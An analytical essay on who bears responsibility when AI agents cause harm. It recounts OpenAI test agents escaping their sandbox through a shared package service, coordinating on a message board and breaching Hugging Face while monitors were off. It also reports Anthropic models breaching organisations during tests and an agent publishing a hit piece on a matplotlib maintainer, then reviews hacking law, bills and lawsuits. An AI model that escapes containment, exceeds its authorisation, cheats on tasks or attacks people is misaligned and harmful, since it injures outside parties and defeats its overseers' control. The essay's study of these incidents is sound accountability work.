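Switching off the filters was defensible, because a test of how well a model can hack is of little use if the model refuses to hack. OpenAI said in July that it had left out its deployment safeguards for that reason. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how much difference the ordinary product setup would have made, and found that the setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That figure is preliminary and comes from OpenAI, but it gives a sense of how different the models in this test were from the ones its customers use.

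The same excuse does not cover monitoring, since watching a test does not make it less useful. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to catch behaviour like this. But even a worse monitor would have had plenty to find, because agents openly discussed how to cheat for days.

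Uber did something similar in Tempe. It had a sensible engineering reason for turning off Volvo's emergency braking, but it put too little in its place.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was at fault for the failure of containment. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. It could hardly have predicted those particular flaws. But it relied too heavily on the package service. All the agents could reach the service, which had its own connection to the internet, so compromising it was enough to let them out. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents misusing it.

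Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the service and it went down. Responders investigated the next day, found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service, and took it offline.

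Over the next two days OpenAI removed the shared login the agents had exploited, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. It rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by shortly after midnight UTC agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

OpenAI had closed the security hole but had not changed any of the conditions that led the agents to look for one. The test still included impossible tasks, OpenAI was still running it on the persistent model, and the monitors were still off.

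OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered. That may well be true, but it is odd, since the responders on 27 June had known about the board. The technical report also attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them off course. But OpenAI could have known about each of these in advance. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had deliberately trained the models to be persistent, and its staff had seen agents talking to each other in May, but nobody connected the three.

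A later review found another warning sign, the most specific one. In May, during unrelated training work, agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins to search for files and create a repository. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but the May incident makes it hard to argue that no one could have foreseen Hugging Face as a target.

None of this shows that any one employee was to blame. One team saw the first signs, an on-call group judged the second, and different leaders dealt with the third. OpenAI has not named any of them, which at least spares an on-call engineer from becoming the moral crumple zone. But an organisation can be careless even when each of its members has a decent excuse, and OpenAI comes close to conceding this. It says that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response" and that weaknesses in how it escalated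 them contributed to the incident. There is therefore little room for the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. OpenAI could not have foreseen the route its agents took, but by 5 July it had good evidence that they would look for one, and it could have kept the test switched off.

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues limited them to seven questions about how the agents behaved, and excluded the quality of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI did cooperate in part, since two of their three visits were extensions it offered so that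 they could fill gaps in the data. In Tempe, however, a public agency chose what to investigate, including how Uber supervised its drivers, while the agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not let them examine how OpenAI supervised its agents.

OpenAI's admissions are still believable, since a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored. Its remedies also suggest that it sees fault in its own oversight and training. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models of this capability use tools in tests or training. Staff must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI also plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

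### Other companies' tests, and the outside tester

Other incidents make "rare and unexpected" a doubtful description. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

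Anthropic's case is much like OpenAI's in that there was no customer, nobody seems to have wanted the harm, and configuring the test correctly would have been an easy precaution. Calling the test "misconfigured" implies human error, because a person configures a test. There were several such cases within a few months, so by August no developer could reasonably claim to have had no idea that an agent might leave its test.

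After a breach in one of its own tests, Meta pointed to Irregular, the outside firm that did the testing. This is probably the closest a developer can get to blaming the user when it has no user. Meta might even be right, because an outside tester is a kind of deployer. It gives the model its tasks and may also control what the model can reach, so a tester that leaves a path to the internet open has been careless.

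But a tester is in a different position from a motorist who bought a car. The developer picks the tester, pays it, decides which version of the model to hand over, and probably knows more about what the model did in earlier tests. If the developer hands over a persistent model with its safeguards turned down and doesn't mention previous escapes, the tester lacks most of the information needed to prevent the harm. If the developer did warn the tester and the tester ignored the warning, the tester bears much more of the blame. Knowing that the tester did it therefore settles very little without knowing what the developer told the tester about the model and which of them set up the network.

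Developers also need outsiders to test their models. A testing firm that expects to be blamed for whatever a model does will either charge more or insist on weaker tests, and neither would make the models safer.

### The word "rogue"

On 22 July the German broadcaster DW ran a story titled *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI's announcement the day before had not used the word "rogue". The company had called the attack a "security incident during model evaluation", which also obscures who did what, because it makes the attack sound as if it happened by itself. Willison wrote more plainly that OpenAI had confessed that "it was their agent harness that did this". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working.

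The objection to the word "rogue" is that it excuses the company. It implies that the model wronged its maker as well as the victim, and it leaves out the people who switched off the filters, left the monitors off or restarted the test after its agents had taken over the package service. Like "driver error" on a crash report, it shifts blame away from the manufacturer, except that here there is nobody to fine or retrain. It also appeals to newspapers, because a machine that breaks loose is a more exciting story than a company that failed to pass on a warning.

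The reply is that the word describes something real. No one at OpenAI planned the attack, asked for it or knew about it while it was happening. The agents broke explicit instructions. They divided up the work, argued over tactics and in at least one case rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because it looked like manipulation. Among agents with the same kind of task, most joined and a few refused. Saying only that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face would suggest that someone at OpenAI decided to do it, and would hide the most worrying thing about the case, which is that a group of agents can mount a serious attack without a person directing it.

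The reply is right about the agents' choices, and the critics can accept all of it, because a company could have been careless in letting the attack happen even if no person planned it. The word "rogue" implies that no person planned the attack, and it tends to make people forget to ask whether the company was careless.

Calling the agents rogue is slightly misleading. A rogue employee abandons what the employer wanted and pursues something else, but for the most part these agents were still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI had trained them to be persistent and had sometimes rewarded the methods they used. Some agents, however, stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. One of them wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. That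 is closer to going rogue, and OpenAI thinks it grew out of training its models to cooperate.

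## Hacking law when no person meant to hack

If a person had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did in July, prosecutors would have an ordinary hacking case. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists unauthorised access, compromised credentials, exploited vulnerabilities and information taken from production systems, all of which American law would normally prohibit. But legislators wrote hacking laws for people who know they are hacking.

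### What a person has to intend

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Like most criminal laws, it requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Lawyers usually rank these states of mind, from worst to least bad, as wanting the harm, knowing that it is practically certain, consciously running a serious risk of it (recklessness), and missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed (negligence).

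Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) set out the main offences in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr. These include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly sending code to intentionally cause damage. It is also an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and then recklessly cause damage.

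OpenAI's staff meant the agents to stay inside a sandbox. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call these break-ins intentional on the companies' part.

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could still use the recklessness provision. OpenAI ran a model that was good at exploiting software, deliberately turned off its safeguards and left it a restricted route to the internet, which could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. But in the wording they quote, the recklessness concerns the damage and the access has to be intentional, so the provision doesn't cover a company that carelessly lets its agents out.

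They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage nobody wanted. But Porsche had chosen to send that update. Amazon's suit against Perplexity over a shopping agent is limited as a guide in the same way, because Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon's site.

The agents came closer to the required state of mind than anyone at OpenAI did. Some wrote in their chains of thought that they had no authorisation, and went ahead. But the CFAA punishes people and companies, not software. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work for its benefit, so a court that treated AI agents like employees could easily convict OpenAI, whose test the agents were trying to pass. Courts would probably hesitate to treat them that way, because the rule about employees assumes that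 the employee is guilty too. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

### The worm that got away from its author

The closest precedent began in November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor the networks' security was. His worm got into computers by exploiting bugs in two common programs and trust settings between machines, and by guessing passwords.

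Morris tried to make the worm harmless. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each machine already had a copy before installing another. He worried that programmers could stop it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would come back to the same machine. Copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

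A jury convicted Morris, and the judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. At the time, the statute covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and, by doing so, stopped others from using them and caused a loss. The court held that the word "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had meant to enter other people's machines, so it was no defence that he had meant no harm.

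Cohen and colleagues cite the Morris case because the worm, like the agents, did its damage without further direction from its creator. But Morris chose to enter strangers' computers and misjudged what would follow, while OpenAI chose to keep its agents out of them and misjudged whether its containment would hold. Under the court's reading, Morris is guilty and OpenAI's position is, if anything, stronger. That is uncomfortable, because OpenAI had weeks of warnings and Morris had none. Morris also wrote the instruction that made his worm spread too fast, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

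The CFAA can deal with the modern equivalent of Morris, someone who sends an agent to probe strangers' security without permission and finds that it has shut down a hospital.

### Looking for a guilty person

The Trump administration has so far focused on people who meant to commit a crime. On 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", including people who use agents to steal data for later criminal use. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies testing agents now face more risk of prosecution. That's possible, but the order's wording describes people who use AI as a tool to commit crimes.

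Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, took a similar position at a congressional hearing in mid-September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had opened his own investigation, questioned him about the AI break-ins. Patel said the bureau should spend its resources on people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the FBI could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. That second point is about misuse, but no criminal took anything from OpenAI in July, and the attack that month has no suspect under Patel's test.

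The best argument for this approach is that criminal law should punish only people with guilty minds. A conviction condemns a person and can send them to prison, and someone who tried to prevent a break-in does not deserve the same condemnation as a burglar. If the victims need compensation, a civil court can order it without convicting anyone.

Prosecution could also make companies less willing to look for break-ins. Anthropic found its three by reviewing its own test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything. If such discoveries could be used to prosecute the company, a cautious lawyer would advise against reviewing the transcripts. Prosecutors who needed an individual to charge might also choose the on-call staff who advised in June that the test could continue, much as Rafaela Vasquez was charged after the Uber crash.

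These are good reasons not to treat OpenAI's staff as burglars, but weaker reasons for ruling out criminal law altogether, because a guilty mind has never meant only a wish to do harm. Drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they did not want, and prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Even the CFAA covers recklessness about damage. Patel's standard is narrower than any of these, since a developer that takes no precautions is as safe from the FBI as one that takes every precaution, provided neither wants a crime.

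The administration may not hold to it. Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, has said the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and could decide whether to make an example of such a company. By late September the FBI had not announced any investigation.

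British law has the same gap. Mishcon de Reya observes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access, and asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of serious cyber harm.

### California takes away one defence

California has addressed the question in civil law, which carries no prison sentences. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026, after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

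Under this rule, a company can still describe its agents as "rogue" to journalists, but it can no longer use their independence as a defence in a California civil court. The rule is also a legal rather than philosophical response to Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, since it bars this defence whether or not anyone could have controlled the machine.

The rule does not make anyone liable, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a plaintiff who claims negligence still has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and a causal link to the harm. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

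Two of those matter here. A developer may not argue that the agent did it, but it may still argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, which in many cases is nearly the same argument. It may also still argue that its customer was at fault, which is the user-misconduct framing. Allowing this is sensible for a law about evidence, because sometimes the customer is at fault. But when an agent harms a stranger, the developer's easiest remaining argument in court will often be to blame whoever was running the agent. The section also covers people who used the AI, so the customer cannot blame the agent either.

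OpenAI had no customer to blame in July, which makes the case an unusually clean test of what remains.

### A nonprofit sues OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The suit appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

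Hugging Face, not LASST, was the victim, and it could have tried to sue because the CFAA allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to do so. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report.

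LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. The claim seems weak because the group chose to hold the briefings, but it might survive because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna.

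The main accusation is that OpenAI broke the state's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or "causes" someone or something to access it. "Causes" fits OpenAI much better than the federal wording does, because OpenAI launched the agents and so caused the access in the plain sense of the word. The difficulty is showing that it did so "knowingly".

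Section 1714.46 can't remove that difficulty, because a company that says "we did not know" is denying something the plaintiff has to prove, not pleading that the machine acted alone. LASST seems aware of this. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it alleges both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

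Wilful blindness means suspecting that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out. OpenAI's known record looks more like ordinary disorganisation, with different teams each seeing part of the problem. A court might combine what the teams knew, as a federal appeals court let a jury do with a bank's employees in 1987. Even then, OpenAI would be treated as knowing that its agents might escape again, which falls short of knowing that they were breaking into Hugging Face.

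An OpenAI spokesperson called the Hugging Face incident "serious" and said the suit is "completely without merit", without explaining why. OpenAI's lawyers will probably dispute that LASST was injured and that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

LASST wants a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to access computers without authorisation or cause its agents to do so. But its main part, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, would also cover only "knowingly" accessing systems, so a repeat of what happened in July might not clearly breach it. Lotz reports that LASST also wants the court to ban unfair business practices that threaten serious harm. That ban could matter more, because it could cover the decisions to switch off the filters and set impossible tasks.

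### Making the company answer for running the agent

In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed to change the federal hacking offence. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act would make an operator liable under the CFAA for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

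The rule for operators requires that a person knowingly ran the agent, rather than knowingly broke in. A person always decides to run the agent, so the rule avoids the problem that defeats the CFAA. OpenAI certainly ran its agents knowingly.

It is less clear who has to be reckless. MeriTalk says it is the agent, but a court would struggle to say what recklessness means for software. Hawley himself says in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". That version makes more sense, and a court could apply it to OpenAI's restart of the test on 7 July.

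The rule for developers would make the July case fairly easy. OpenAI knew its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The argument would be about what safeguards were reasonable, and OpenAI had monitors that it did not use on this test.

It is also the harder rule to defend. "Reason to know" is close to negligence, and Murphy has said the bill would make the heads of AI companies "face prison time". Anyone who thinks criminal punishment should require a guilty mind should dislike that. A small developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could become a criminal because it misjudged what the model could do. The objection is weaker against civil liability, so Congress could keep the civil half and limit the criminal half to recklessness. A recklessness standard would still cover a company that sees its agents escape and restarts them unchanged.

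### Negligence or strict liability

If the question is only who pays, the main choice is between negligence and strict liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said state tort law could already provide some accountability because courts have long adapted it to new situations. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

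Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that if you own a tiger and don't lock its cage, you are responsible for what it does. The analogy fits the dispute, perhaps better than he intended, because keeping a tiger is so dangerous that under the common law the owner is generally liable for an attack even if he locked the cage and was otherwise careful.

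Negligence would probably be enough for what happened in July, because monitoring the test would have been cheap. Strict liability matters when a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agents get out anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in would cost its victims $50 million and that a year of risky testing has a 10 percent chance of causing one. Spending $3 million on precautions would cut the chance to 2 percent and reduce expected harm by $4 million. Spending another $2 million would cut the chance to 1 percent but reduce expected harm by only $500,000. A reasonable developer would therefore spend the first $3 million but not the other $2 million.

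That leaves a 2 percent chance of a $50 million loss, or $1 million a year on average. The victims bear that loss under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability. If the testing is worth $3.5 million to the developer, the developer will go ahead under negligence, where it pays only the $3 million, but not under strict liability, where it would face $4 million in costs. The full cost is $4 million under either rule, so strict liability gives the better result unless the testing also benefits other people.

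Tests of how well a model can hack often help the public as well as the company, and a rule that makes them expensive could leave dangerous abilities undiscovered. That is a serious argument for treating safety tests differently from ordinary use. The argument is weaker when the company running the test is also racing to build the model.

Strict liability also saves the victim from proving what went wrong inside the company. If a developer were less forthcoming than OpenAI, a victim who had to prove negligence might never learn that there had been warnings.

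The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made one of the fullest arguments for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts treat building and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, the category that covers blasting with explosives. He also worries that the threat of a lawsuit would not deter disasters so large that no company could pay for them. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse, even when the company did not act maliciously. The Hugging Face attack is a plausible example, since it did limited damage but showed that hundreds of agents could organise an attack without a person in charge.

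Existing law may not go that far. American courts usually reserve the abnormally dangerous category for activities that stay very risky even with reasonable care, so the category fits less well the easier the July incident would have been to prevent. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, without injury or property damage, and much of the harm an agent does to a company's servers might count as purely financial.

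Negligence is also hard to apply when nobody could foresee the harm. Ryan Calo warned in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that machines behaving in ways nobody planned would strain the law's reliance on what people can foresee, and could leave victims without a perpetrator. The July incident was easier, because OpenAI had warnings about the kind of harm even if it could not predict how it would happen. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Matthew Tokson, Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin called on governments to regulate AI technology itself as well as its individual uses. Regulators could then act before there is a victim to sue.

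Hawley talks as though he favours strict liability, but his proposals are more lenient. He told the September hearing that people who make a faulty product that causes harm "have to pay for it" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His bill with Murphy depends on recklessness and reasonable safeguards. His earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would class AI systems as products but make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). That is a negligence standard, so a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing even if its system caused harm.

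### Laws written for products on sale

The AI LEAD Act has another limit. Hawley promoted it as a way for parents and consumers to sue over AI products that harm them. But when Hugging Face was attacked in July, it was not OpenAI's consumer, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is similar. The state sued in June 2026 under its consumer-protection law. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, explains that Florida wants a court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance and find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. Claims like these suit harms to people who use a chatbot, but they are of little help when an agent escapes from a test. On 28 September Florida also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI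 from developing models without independent oversight. That request does cover work in the laboratory, but the case behind it is about a product sold to consumers.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of the problem because its sponsors presented it as a safeguard against AI systems that slip out of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown, and companies that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

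The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) decides who is covered through several tests:

- The AI system must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.
- The company must make the system available to third parties, for example through a hosted service.
- The company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.
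- The incident must have happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

The main model in the July attack would fail both the availability test and the revenue test, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. Read literally, the revenue test could also exclude a model on sale, because one released in 2026 has no 2025 revenue. A court could avoid that result by counting all of a company's models as one technology, but the bill defines the technology as an AI system that cost a certain amount to develop, which suggests counting each model separately.

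The department could fix part of this itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, taking into account national security and hacking ability. But the bill does not give the department the same power over the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing.

That exclusion might not protect OpenAI. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment", and by 11 July the agents were on Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI did not control. On that reading, the incident began inside a test and continued outside it. OpenAI would answer that the agents were still working on the test, and that "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats the question as open.

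The dates help explain the mismatch. A draft of the bill dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, already contained the exclusion, so its drafters had no reason to think about a test that escaped. Excluding tests is also reasonable in most cases, because a tester who provokes bad behaviour in a sealed system should not have to file an emergency report. A narrower exclusion could cover only tests whose effects stay within the tester's own systems.

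Even with perfect definitions, the bill would have done little in July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time after 8 July, but it didn't know what they were doing, so a shutdown switch would not have helped. Several of the powers the bill requires, such as ending user access and suspending accounts, are also meant for dealing with customers, and no customer was involved in this attack.

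The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), comes closer to regulating the right thing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits of developers according to their revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". These provisions concern the company and its conduct, so they apply whether or not a model is on sale. The July attack probably was not an imminent catastrophe, but an auditor might have asked why the monitors were off.

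### Where the suits and bills stand

At the start of December 2026, only California's rule was law. The federal bills were still pending, and the courts had not yet answered any of the questions the lawsuits raise.

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| California Civil Code section 1714.46 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| LASST's suit against OpenAI | No ruling seems to have followed the filing on 29 September |
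| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman | The request for an injunction was pending at the start of October |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators announced it on 1 October, and it was still a proposal on 9 November |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Trahan proposed changes on 19 November, without new bill text |
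| AI LEAD Act | A proposal since September 2025 |

In a newer lawsuit, filed on 12 November, several nonprofits asked a California court to freeze five companies' development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The companies include Anthropic and OpenAI. The suit is about a danger the plaintiffs expect, so it avoids arguments over who meant to hack whom, but they will have to persuade a judge to halt that development over a harm that has not happened.

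Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before 3 January, when any bills it has not passed expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu joins the House leadership in January, and Murphy will be in the Senate majority. Hawley will lose the subcommittee chair he used for the September hearing. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, can still veto any bill Congress passes.

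States may act first. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and section 1714.46 is short enough for another state to copy easily. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. That probably wouldn't cover a rule about which defences a company may use in court, and Trahan's proposed changes would let states keep more protective laws anyway.

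## Customers who run AI agents, and contracts that hold them responsible

Most agents, unlike those in OpenAI's July test, work for someone outside the company that trained the model. That person chose to start the agent, even if they did not choose what it did next.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free and widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change meant to speed up the library. Willison (2026) thought it was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected the change because the volunteers had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

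The agent replied with a link to an article about Shambaugh on its own website. The article was about 1,100 words long and contained obvious factual errors. In the passage quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It also accused him of "gatekeeping".

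The agent's owner came forward anonymously about six days later. Shambaugh published the owner's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The owner had used OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act through a computer's tools and accounts, and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog often about its work so the owner could read the blog instead of dealing with messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

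The owner had asked for a blog and for replies to critics, but denied asking for an attack on Shambaugh or reading the article before it went up. After people complained, the owner told the agent "you should act more professional" and, by their own account, nothing else. The agent published an apology but left the attack online. The owner let the agent run for six more days and did not explain why.

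Nobody can check the owner's statement. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials, so the owner probably left out a "not". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20 percent that the owner directed it, and 5 percent that there was no agent. Part of his evidence is the account's activity record, which The Shamblog reports shows work at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the article published eight hours in. That is good evidence that an agent was running, but the owner could still have sent it a short message during those eight hours.

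### How much of the blame is the owner's

The owner also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be "an asshole". The agent was invited to rewrite the file, and the owner did not know when the lines about backing down and free speech had appeared.

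Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Someone who read it beforehand might have expected a few rude comments but probably not a researched attack on a named person, which counts somewhat in the owner's favour. But the owner could have seen the risk without foreseeing this particular article, because they had told a program to be combative, let it publish anything under its own name, and read the results only afterwards, if at all. If the version Shambaugh thinks most likely is right, the owner was careless but not malicious.

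The owner could also have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else, by reading each article before it went up. The companies that made the models were in a poor position to help, because the owner switched between several models and no company saw everything the agent was doing. The makers of OpenClaw could have done more. One reader of Shambaugh's blog described an agent he was building that would have left the article as a draft until its owner approved it, and OpenClaw could have a setting like that on by default.

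The agent later posted a comment disputing that its owner was responsible, on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, while an owner can do little to an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused. It is also wrong, because an owner can turn an agent off or take away its website, which is more control than most bosses have over what their staff do.

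His more basic problem was that he did not know who the owner was. He wants owners to be liable and agents to be traceable to them. Liability is of little use to a victim who cannot trace the agent to its owner.

### Software as its user's tool

Shambaugh had no contract with the owner, so any claim he made would start from the general law on whose act it was. The usual reference in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarised the law on people who act for others. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user has the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool.

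This removes a defence that employers sometimes have. An employer can avoid paying for harm done by an employee who had gone off on business of his own, but a user can't make that argument about a tool. But the rule doesn't make the user pay for all harm done while using the tool. A driver whose brakes fail without warning usually owes nothing if he had looked after the car, and the injured person sues the carmaker or the garage.

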